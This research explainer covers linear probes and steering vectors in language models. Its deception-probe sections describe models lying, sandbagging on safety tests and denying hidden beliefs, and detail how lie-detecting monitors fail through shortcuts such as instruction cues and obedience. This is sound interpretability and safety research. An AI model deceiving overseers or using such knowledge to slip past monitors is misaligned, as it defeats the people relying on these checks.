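A spurious correlation is harder to catch, because new examples of the same kind contain it too. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for baseball texts and −1 for others, and the second is 3 for news reports and −3 for recipes. If all the baseball texts in the training data are news reports and all the others are recipes, the activations are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and logistic regression with an L2 penalty returns a direction proportional to (1, 3). The probe gets a perfect score on validation data with the same correlation. But projecting onto (1, 3) gives −8 for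 a recipe for ballpark hot dogs, at (1, −3), and 8 for a news report about the weather, at (−1, 3), so the AUROC on texts like these is 0.

A change like this between training and test data is a distribution shift. It hurts the probe only if it breaks the correlation. On texts that are neither news nor recipes, with a second coordinate of 0, the same probe has an AUROC of 1. An L1 penalty would do worse here, since it would put all the weight on the larger coordinate and the probe would no longer detect baseball. Pure noise would give an AUROC of about 0.5, so a much lower value suggests that the probe relies on something whose correlation with the label has reversed.

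New texts also share most of their words with the training texts, so a probe can do well on them by memorising words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well probes can memorise. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, for which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

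A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes had almost the same accuracy on parts of speech, but the network's result is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar, because the network could have scored nearly as well by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

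*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on a control task measures the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74% on a control task with random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the other tests suggested the opposite. The objection seems right, because activations identify the current word very well and so account for part of the success on the control task. Control tasks are more informative when they target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. Activations from early positions in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising the position. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which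 leaves only position to learn. The real probes' AUROC was higher than this control's by an average of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another.

Even if a probe detects the right concept, the model may not use it, since later layers may ignore some of what a probe can decode. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), Galeone and others found that the direction for whether a model recognises a subject was orthogonal to the one for refusing to answer questions about it. A probe for recognition could therefore be very accurate and still reveal little about what makes the model refuse.

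### Deception probes: the original result

Deception is a good test of all this because a deception detector is most useful where nobody has labelled examples. Most recent work on it builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and others at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), each training example contains a true fact, such as one about the blue whale, inserted as the model's answer. The instruction before it is either "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" or the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The probe reads all of the answer's tokens except the last five, so it reads only the part before the statement becomes true or false. The words in that part are identical in both classes, so whatever separates the classes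 must come from the instruction.

Goldowsky-Dill and others trained a logistic regression on activations from layer 22 of Llama-3.3-70B and averaged its scores across tokens. They tested it on situations very different from the training data, such as a model hiding its insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 on such datasets. On role-played scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, the AUROC was 0.964.

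In the headline result, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a threshold set for 1% false alarms on ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from the pooled scores of all tokens, although the probe judges an answer by the mean score of its tokens. With the threshold set on mean scores, the catch rate on the role-played scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't change the AUROC of 0.964, because AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

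### Do deception probes carry over?

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. The AUROC averaged 0.689, but ranged from 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they can otherwise state correctly, to 0.984 when the model had to convince someone of a lie. Probes trained on each dataset's own examples reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect the lies, but the original probe was using the wrong part of it.

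Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive. The result is equally consistent with the probes detecting whatever a particular instruction does to the activations, including putting the model into a role. The standard probe did flag a lot of harmless fiction. When the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company, the probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX.

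Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on the role-played scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 when the model reported on its trades, and 0.606 for deliberate underperformance. They then restricted the probe to about 8 to 15 principal components of the training activations. They still fitted the probe's weights only on role-play, but used labelled examples from the new setting to choose which components to keep. The two lower scores rose by 0.22 and 0.23. The probe had therefore learned something general from the role-play data, but directions that worked only for role-play interfered with it.

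The components are harder to choose without labels from the new setting. Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each component and judge whether it would apply elsewhere. This raised one score from 0.706 to 0.881, but another only from 0.606 to 0.662.

### What the probes pick up instead

Von Klinski and colleagues tested for particular shortcuts by having models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, each answer appeared after the instruction that produced it, so a probe could identify the false answers from the instruction alone. In the second, both answers were placed after the character's instruction. In the third, the model was told to use square brackets, and the candidate answers to 7 + 6 were "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, and "[11]", which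 is wrong but obeys it.

The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for ranking true answers above false ones. All four probes are logistic regressions and differ mainly in their training data.

| Training data | Own instruction | Same instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill: true facts, honest or deceptive instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| 129,776 true and false replies, matched by prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
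| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe drops below chance once the instruction no longer separates the classes. A monitor that ranks true statements as more suspicious than false ones is of little use, even if it was meant to detect deceptive intent rather than lies as von Klinski and colleagues define them. They count any answer that contradicts the normal assistant's beliefs as a lie, even one that the character believes.

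The probe trained on 129,776 matched replies passes the second test but fails the third almost completely. Its examples have the same prompt in both classes, yet truth apparently still correlated with obedience in them. More examples of the same kind could not have fixed this. Adding questions where the system prompt calls for the wrong answer did help, because the true answer is then the disobedient one. The perfect score on the third test is unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues built the training data to remove this shortcut. The 0.976 is better evidence, because the characters did not appear in the training data. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that other shortcuts remain. On Gemma 4, another probe passed all their tests for particular shortcuts almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instruction.

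All of these lies come from prompts. Cooney and colleagues also fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, for example that they assume the user is female, and to deny it when asked. The models' written reasoning, which the probes didn't read, mentioned the hidden belief, which is some evidence that the denials were lies. The Goldowsky-Dill recipe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on these denials, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the failure comes from a threshold that no longer fits.

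The probe's balanced accuracy was also 0.5 when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to make an ordinary model keep the user's gender secret, so fine-tuning is not the only cause of the failure. A different probe, which reads the activation as the model answers "did you lie?", reached 0.85 on the prompted model and 0.65 on the fine-tuned models overall.

Model size may account for some of the disagreement between studies. Bajwa and Poesio's version for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.706 on the role-played scenarios, compared with 0.964 on the 70B model. Cooney and colleagues also found that detection of prompted lies improved with capability across 31 models. But the failures that von Klinski and colleagues found were on the same 70B model that Goldowsky-Dill and others used, so a larger model doesn't remove the shortcuts.

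### Safeguards

The most direct protection against a likely shortcut is to include negatives that share it. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, 29% of the negatives are cases in which the assistant agrees with the user and the user is right. A probe that has learned only to detect agreement will get these wrong. But it would still rank a sycophantic reply above the other 71% of negatives and tie on the rest, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or 0.855. The best probe's AUROC of 0.879 on a new topic is hardly better, if that test set has a similar mix. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't check for this shortcut. Comparing sycophantic replies only with replies that agree with a user who is right would show whether the probe detects more than agreement.

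A word-count baseline is a logistic regression whose inputs are the number of times each word occurs in the text. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary. McKenzie and colleagues used such a classifier to find and remove training examples whose labels could be predicted from words like "trivial". The baseline should count every word the model has processed, because activations also contain information about earlier text. On the Goldowsky-Dill training pairs, word counts from the answer alone give an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and word counts that include the instruction give 1. Simpler cues are also worth checking. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts that Kantamneni and colleagues examined, the AI texts ended in a full stop more often, which a last-token probe can detect directly.

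Test data should not contain the same shortcuts as the training data. In *Rift* (2026), a lie probe trained on geography had a perfect AUROC on science and history. But, as *Rift* points out, every lie in every subject came from the same "fiction game" prompt and every honest answer from a short direct question, so the probe could still tell them apart by the prompt. Most of Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes scored above 0.95 on a new dataset where, as in training, honest and deceptive examples differed only in their instructions, but none scored above 0.706 when the answers differed instead.

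Kramár and colleagues held out whole kinds of input, including long documents and attempts to trick the model, and chose thresholds on data that differ from the test sets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains its probes on lies that the model was instructed to tell, then scores the probes on up to three other kinds of lie. It also helps to train a second probe on the new kind of data, as Natarajan and colleagues and Yoo and Skapars did. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) does the same and calls this second probe an "upper-bound probe". If the second probe does well where the original fails, better training data may close the gap. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding only 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it significantly.

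## Why the best direction for detection can be poor for steering

Even a linear probe that has learned the right concept can give a poor steering direction. To tell two classes apart, a classifier has to cancel out irrelevant variation in the activations, so it puts weight on coordinates that carry no information about the concept by themselves. These weights make the score more accurate, but adding the same direction to an activation changes those coordinates when they should have stayed as they were.

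### The best linear classifier

Suppose the activations in each class vary around their average with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and let $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ be the true difference between the averages, as before. Along a direction $w$, the average scores of the two classes differ by $w \cdot \delta$, and the scores within each class have variance $w^\top \Sigma w$. A good detector has a large difference and a small variance. Linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, therefore maximises

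$$J(w) = \frac{(w\cdot\delta)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\Sigma w = \frac{w^\top\Sigma w}{w\cdot\delta}\;\delta$$

The fraction is a single number, which affects only the length of $w$, so the best direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$.

If the activations in both classes also follow normal distributions, no other score, linear or nonlinear, has a higher AUROC. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression then finds the same direction, given unlimited data. With limited data, the match is approximate. For instance, if the L2 penalty is very weak, the probe finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes' training examples.

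The directions $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ and $\delta$ are the same only if $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, meaning that multiplying it by $\Sigma$ changes only its length. This happens if activations within the classes vary equally in all directions, or if $\delta$ lies along a principal component of that variation.

### An example with two coordinates

Let the average activation be (0, 0) for texts that are not about baseball and (1, 0) for texts that are, so $\delta = (1, 0)$. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Then

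$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The best classifier is therefore proportional to (1, −0.8), although the second coordinate has the same average in both classes.

For normal distributions, the difference between a random positive score and a random negative one has mean $w\cdot\delta$ and variance $2\,w^\top\Sigma w$, so

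$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Along $\delta$ the AUROC is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.76. Along (1, −0.8) the averages are still 1 apart, but the variance within each class is only 0.36, and the AUROC rises to 0.88.

The classifier does better because it uses the second coordinate to correct the first. Suppose baseball and a news-report style both raise the first coordinate, but only the style raises the second. A weather report at (1.6, 2) scores 1.6 along $\delta$, well above the threshold of 0.5, because of its style. The classifier subtracts 0.8 times 2 and gets 0. A poem about baseball at (0.2, −1) scores 0.2 along $\delta$, but the classifier scores it 1.

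This correction hurts steering. Adding $\delta$ to the average activation without baseball gives (1, 0), the average with baseball. Adding the classifier's direction instead gives (1, −0.8), so the output should become more about baseball but also less like a news report. Real texts also rarely produce this combination, because the two coordinates usually rise and fall together, so later layers may respond to it in unexpected ways.

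The mismatch can be much larger. If the first coordinate were ten times as large in every activation, the classifier would need to divide its first weight by ten to give the same scores, and its direction would be proportional to (1, −8). The AUROC would still be 0.88, but this direction would be 83 degrees from $\delta$, and adding it would mostly change the style.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they used classifiers to find which parts of the brain respond to a task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call the classifier's weights a filter, because they extract a signal from the data. The signal's pattern is how it appears in the data. In one of their examples, two conditions differ only in the first of two measurement channels, yet the best classifier gives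 the second channel twice the weight. A surgeon who relied on such weights could remove the wrong tissue.

Steering calls for the pattern, since the aim is to change the activation as the concept itself would. Haufe and colleagues prove that a filter $w$ has exactly one corresponding pattern,

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h\, w}{\operatorname{Var}(w\cdot h)}$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the activations, with both classes pooled. Each entry of $a$ is the covariance between one coordinate and the score, divided by the variance of the score.

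For the best classifier, the pattern is $\delta$ up to a constant. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes, then $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$ gives $\Sigma w = \delta$. Using the covariance of the pooled classes instead only adds another multiple of $\delta$. In the example, $\Sigma$ times (1, −0.8) is (1 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.36, 0), so the unwanted second entry disappears. A researcher can therefore turn a probe into a steering direction by multiplying it by the covariance matrix. However, the result only approximates $\delta$ when the probe is trained on limited data, and subtracting the averages is simpler.

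In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared filters and patterns in image networks, using concepts they could insert themselves, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion. They measured how adding the concept to an image changed the activations, then computed the cosine between this change and each direction. In every convolutional layer of one network, and on all three datasets, the difference in means was closer to the change, while the classifier separated the images better. The concept activation vectors of Kim and colleagues are filters, so this is a reason to doubt their use as steering directions. The cosine favours the difference in means, because the target is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept, but steering is supposed to reproduce that same difference.

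### When nobody knows which direction the model reads

Later layers may read the concept along a direction other than $\delta$. EleutherAI's proof addresses this uncertainty by showing that $\delta$ is the best choice in the worst case.

1. Assume that the model reads the concept with a linear function $\eta(h) = \beta\cdot h + c$, where $\beta$ is unknown. Adding $\alpha u$ to the activation, with $u$ of length 1 and $\alpha$ positive, changes the reading by $\alpha\,\beta\cdot u$. Steering works only if $\beta\cdot u$ is positive.
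2. Assume also that $\eta$ predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess does. The labels may contain errors, and the model's concept may differ somewhat from the researcher's.
3. Then $\beta\cdot\delta$ must be positive. If it weren't, $\eta$ would on average score the positives no higher than the negatives, and replacing all its scores with their overall average would not increase the loss. (This holds for cross-entropy and most other losses used for classification.) Conversely, any $\beta$ with $\beta\cdot\delta > 0$ satisfies the assumption after suitable rescaling and with a suitable $c$.
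4. So $\beta$ can have any component perpendicular to $\delta$. If $u$ is not parallel to $\delta$, some permitted $\beta$ makes $\beta\cdot u$ negative. Only $u = \delta/\lVert\delta\rVert$ always pushes the reading the right way.

In the example, $\beta = (1, 2)$ is permitted because $\beta\cdot\delta = 1$, so adding $\delta$ raises this reading by 1. Adding the classifier's direction, (1, −0.8), changes the reading by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

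The worst-case guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not its size, because $\beta$ can be arbitrarily short. In the worst case, the model also reads the concept poorly. In the example, steering along the classifier's direction moves the reading the wrong way only if the second entry of $\beta$ is more than 1.25 times the first, and such a reading has an AUROC below 0.63. If the model instead used the best classifier, $\beta = (1, -0.8)$, the classifier's direction would be better for steering, because moving an activation by a distance of 1 along it would change the reading by 1.28, compared with 1 along $\delta$.

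The proof assumes that the model reads the concept, that this reading is linear, and that the researcher has $\delta$ without sampling noise. Finding a difference in means does not establish the first assumption, because any labelled dataset has one, even if its labels have no influence on the model's output.

### Erasing a concept

The difference in means, $\delta$, also determines which linear edits hide a concept from linear probes. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. With two classes, a linear edit therefore erases the concept exactly when it maps $\delta$ to zero.

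Removing a probe's direction usually doesn't achieve this. In the example, projecting out (1, −0.8) leaves the averages differing by (0.39, 0.49), and a new probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.5 after projecting out $\delta$. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a classifier, projects out its direction, and repeats. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for their own method, and a classifier could still do better than guessing.

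Their method, LEACE, is the erasing edit that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. For two classes it reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-m)}{w\cdot\delta}\;\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $m$ is the average of all the activations. It measures the concept with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. If both classes in the example are equally common, the mean squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for projecting out $\delta$, which sets the first coordinate to the same value for every text. LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second one predicts, which here is the news style.

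The theorem concerns what a linear probe can find, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the erased information. To test that, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. The loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, but stayed at 0.69 when they erased the same number of random directions. This is good evidence that the model depends on part-of-speech information. How much it does so is less certain, because a cruder eraser raised the loss to 3.24, probably by damaging other information as well. In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, although probes detect it best in earlier layers.

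Making the averages of positive and negative examples equal does not remove every trace of a concept. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), even a linear score can still be informative when measured by AUROC. For example, if every negative example scores 0 and four positives score −3, 1, 1 and 1, both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 0.75.

Making the class averages equal can even increase the nonlinear information about a concept. If the labels are known and the classes are equally common, the smallest edit that does this moves each positive example by $-\delta/2$ and each negative one by $+\delta/2$. Because the shift depends on the label, it adds information about the label to the edited data. In preliminary experiments by EleutherAI, networks trained from scratch on such data were often better at detecting the concept than networks trained on the original data.

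### Tests on language models

Marks and Tegmark compared the two directions in Llama 2 models, using the truth of simple statements as the concept. They computed each direction from one kind of statement, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", and added it while the model judged claims about what Spanish words mean. They also ran the opposite test, subtracting the direction from true statements.

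The table shows the results for false statements. A value of 0 means the direction has no effect, and a value of 1 means the model is as confident that false statements are true as it normally is about true ones.

| Training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference in means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
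| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The difference in means did better than logistic regression in every comparison in the table, even though both kinds of truth probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The exception was turning true statements false on the 70B model, where both kinds of truth direction scored between 0.89 and 1.03 and logistic regression was ahead for two of the four training sets.

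Differences in vector length may explain part of the gap. Marks and Tegmark scaled each probe's direction so that adding it to the average false statement gives the same score on that probe as the average true statement. For the difference in means, the scaled vector is $\delta$ itself. For any other direction, it is the projection of $\delta$ onto that direction, which is always shorter. In the two-coordinate example, the classifier's vector would be (0.61, −0.49), which moves the first coordinate only 61% as far as $\delta$ does. If the two directions were nearly perpendicular, the classifier's vector would be very short.

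The last row of the table is a reason for caution about what such tests measure. Its training data are fragments of text that end in a likely or an unlikely word, with no labels for truth. Probes trained on these fragments are poor truth detectors in general, and do worse than chance on some datasets, but the difference in means steers judgements of truth well. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it steers well because true statements about Spanish words are also much more probable as text than false ones, with a correlation of 0.95 between truth and probability.

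Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tuned the steering strength separately for each direction, so their result is less likely to be due to steering too weakly. They steered LLaMA 7B towards true answers on TruthfulQA, questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. They changed the outputs of the few dozen attention heads where linear probes were most accurate, rather than the residual stream. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.

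Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, since a model could be perfectly truthful by giving only noncommittal answers. The score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with the probes' directions and 42.3% with the difference in means. However, the difference in means also changed the model's next-token probabilities more on ordinary text, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.27, compared with 0.06 for the probes. It may therefore have scored higher partly because it tolerates stronger steering, as Li and colleagues observed.

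*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reflects each activation to the opposite side of the average along the probe's direction, so there is no steering strength to choose. The difference in means again had the largest effect on the output. But a reflection moves activations further along directions in which they vary more, so the size of the push still differs between directions.

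Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, held the side effect constant instead. They chose each direction's strength so that it caused the same divergence on neutral sentences. They also tested a whole range of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

which runs from the best classifier, as $\lambda$ approaches zero, to the difference in means, as $\lambda$ grows. (With fewer examples than dimensions, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and the range ends in a different direction at small $\lambda$.) In the two-coordinate example, $\lambda = 1$ gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.4), with an AUROC of 0.84.

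They tested truthfulness and sentiment on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For both concepts and all three models, the best direction for detection was not the best one for steering. They compared directions at ten layers per model, and in 59 of the 60 cases the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference in means as the best probe was. This is the strongest evidence that detection and steering favor different directions, since neither the length of the vector nor its effect on unrelated text can easily explain the result. But it covers only two concepts, and the directions were computed from the formula rather than taken from trained probes. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, which uses trained probes and many more concepts, shows a similar gap between detection and steering.

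The difference in means was not always the best direction in the range. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27 to 56% stronger effect, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from texts that matched the steering prompts.

Detection and steering are still related. Braun projected the positive and negative activations in each of 36 datasets onto the difference in means, the linear discriminant and a logistic regression's weights, and measured how far apart they were on each. By all three measures, steering with the difference in means was more reliable on datasets with better separation. A high detection score is therefore a reason to expect that some direction will steer the model, but that direction may not be the probe's.

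### Where the concept is stored

Successful steering at a particular place may not mean that the model stores the concept there. Li and colleagues' results seem to suggest that it does, since they got more truthful answers by editing only the heads with the most accurate probes. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated the experiment on Alpaca 7B, editing 16 of its 1,024 heads. Adding the difference in means worked much better at the heads with accurate probes than at random ones, where it often had no noticeable effect.

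Wang and Veitch then replaced the difference in means with the best edit they could find. They trained it on pairs of true and false answers to make the true answer more probable, and let it change only the outputs of the chosen heads. At the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, this edit was about as good as fine-tuning across all the heads, but at 16 random heads it was often equally good. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, editing any one of five matched full fine-tuning, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

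The trained edits had more freedom than a fixed vector because their strength could depend on the activation. They may trigger truthful answers through some other route, so their success is weak evidence about where the model normally represents truth. Edits in many other places can also influence the computation that produces the answer. Comparing with random heads is a useful control, but only if the edit at each head is as effective as possible. With the plain difference in means, the random heads looked irrelevant because the vectors computed there were poor.

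## How a fixed direction is used to steer a model

A researcher can steer a model with a concept direction by adding a multiple of it to the activations, removing their component along it, or setting that component to a chosen value. These operations are easy to compute, but it is harder to choose where to apply them and how strongly. A weak intervention has no visible effect, and a very strong one ruins the generated text.

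### Adding, removing and setting a component

Let $u$ be the concept direction, with length 1. The component of an activation $h$ along $u$ is the dot product $h\cdot u$, the same number that serves as its detection score. The operations are

$$\text{add: } h' = h + \alpha u, \qquad \text{remove: } h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u, \qquad \text{set: } h' = h + (c - h\cdot u)\,u$$

Removing the component is the same as setting it to $c = 0$.

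For example, let $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, so the component of $h$ along $u$ is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Suppose this component averages 1 in texts unrelated to baseball and 4 in texts about baseball.

| Operation | New activation | Component along $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Add $3u$ | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |
| Remove | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Set to 4 | (3.2, 2.6) | 4 |

The part of the activation perpendicular to $u$ is (0.8, −0.6) in every row.

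Addition moves every activation by the same distance. An activation that already had a component of 4 would end up at 7, well beyond the average baseball text. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists this as a major limitation of Contrastive Activation Addition, because the result depends on how much of the behaviour was already present. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the distance between steered activations and their target in Qwen3.6-27B. With plain addition, this distance grew steadily with the steering strength, to about 50 for honesty and 100 for compassion. Two variants with more controlled shifts kept it to about 15 or less.

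Setting the component to a fixed value prevents overshooting, but it also erases real differences, since a passing mention of baseball and a full game report end up with the same value. Removal sets the component to zero, which may not be neutral. In the example, texts without baseball average 1, so removal pushes the activation below that average. Setting the component to 1 would be a better way to remove baseball.

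A one-sided version changes only the activations whose component is too low:

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \tau - h\cdot u)\,u$$

With $\tau = 3$, a component of 2 rises to 3, while a component of 5 does not change. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) calls this activation capping and uses it to keep chat models in their default assistant persona. It sets $\tau$ to the 25th percentile of the components in 912,000 samples, in which the model acted either as the assistant or as some other character. That value is close to the average component for ordinary assistant answers. Capping had useful effects only when applied at several layers at once.

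Anthropic explains that the researchers developed capping as a lighter method because constant steering towards the assistant could hurt a model's capabilities. On 1,100 prompts that try to get harmful answers by giving the model another character to play, capping cut the share of harmful responses from 83% to 41% on Qwen3 32B and from 65% to 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. The capping threshold needs recalibrating for new conditions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds calibrated on English don't transfer to other languages.

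### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Steering usually works best in the middle layers. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tried steering at every layer of two chat models. The best layer varied little between behaviours. It was layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model.

Panickssery and colleagues also added the vector from layer 13 at other layers. It worked even better at some earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information. Activations also get gradually longer from layer to layer, which makes a vector of fixed length a relatively smaller push later on, but this gradual change can hardly explain such a sudden drop by itself.

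Researchers also differ in which tokens they steer. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token after the user's prompt, whereas other studies steer the whole prompt or only its last token. Later tokens take in information from steered earlier ones, so steering more tokens has a larger total effect. Steering at more layers also increases the total effect. A steering strength that works in one study may therefore be far too high or too low in another, even for the same model and vector.

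If we steer with the raw difference $w$ instead of the unit vector $u$, a natural starting point is $\alpha = 1$, which moves the average negative activation to the average positive one.

### Why too much strength ruins the text

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what happens in a simplified model whose token scores are a linear function of the activation. For each token $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, adding $\alpha w$ changes the probability of $z$ from $p(z)$ to

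$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Suppose the model is choosing between "the", "game" and "baseball", with $M$ equal to 0, 2 and 3.

| Strength $\alpha$ | "the" | "game" | "baseball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | <1% | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | <1% | 6% | 94% |

A token becomes more likely as long as its $M$ is above the average $M$ of the tokens the model would currently choose. Steering raises that average, so the probability of "game" first rises and then falls. At a strength of 2, the two baseball words already have 91% of the probability. Stronger steering makes the output only slightly more about baseball and mostly reduces its variety, until the model repeats one word.

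Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derived how much steering raises the cross-entropy on ordinary text. For small $\alpha$, the increase is $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2$ times the variance of $M(z)$, averaged over contexts. It has no term proportional to $\alpha$ because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum. Doubling a small $\alpha$ therefore quadruples the increase, while the concept's probability at first grows roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. This is a reason to expect gentle steering to do little damage.

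Real transformers rescale the activation to a standard length before they compute token scores. If the steering vector is perpendicular to the activation and equally long, rescaling shrinks the original content to 71% of its former size. If the vector is three times as long, 32% is left. With a long enough vector, the scores depend almost entirely on the steering direction rather than the prompt, so the model cannot follow instructions.

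Tests on eleven language models mostly agreed with the theory. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths. The share of outputs that expressed the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve, except where punctuation marks became the most likely tokens. The claim that steering always does damage applies to general text and doesn't rule out gains on a task the model does badly, such as the truthfulness questions used by Li and colleagues.

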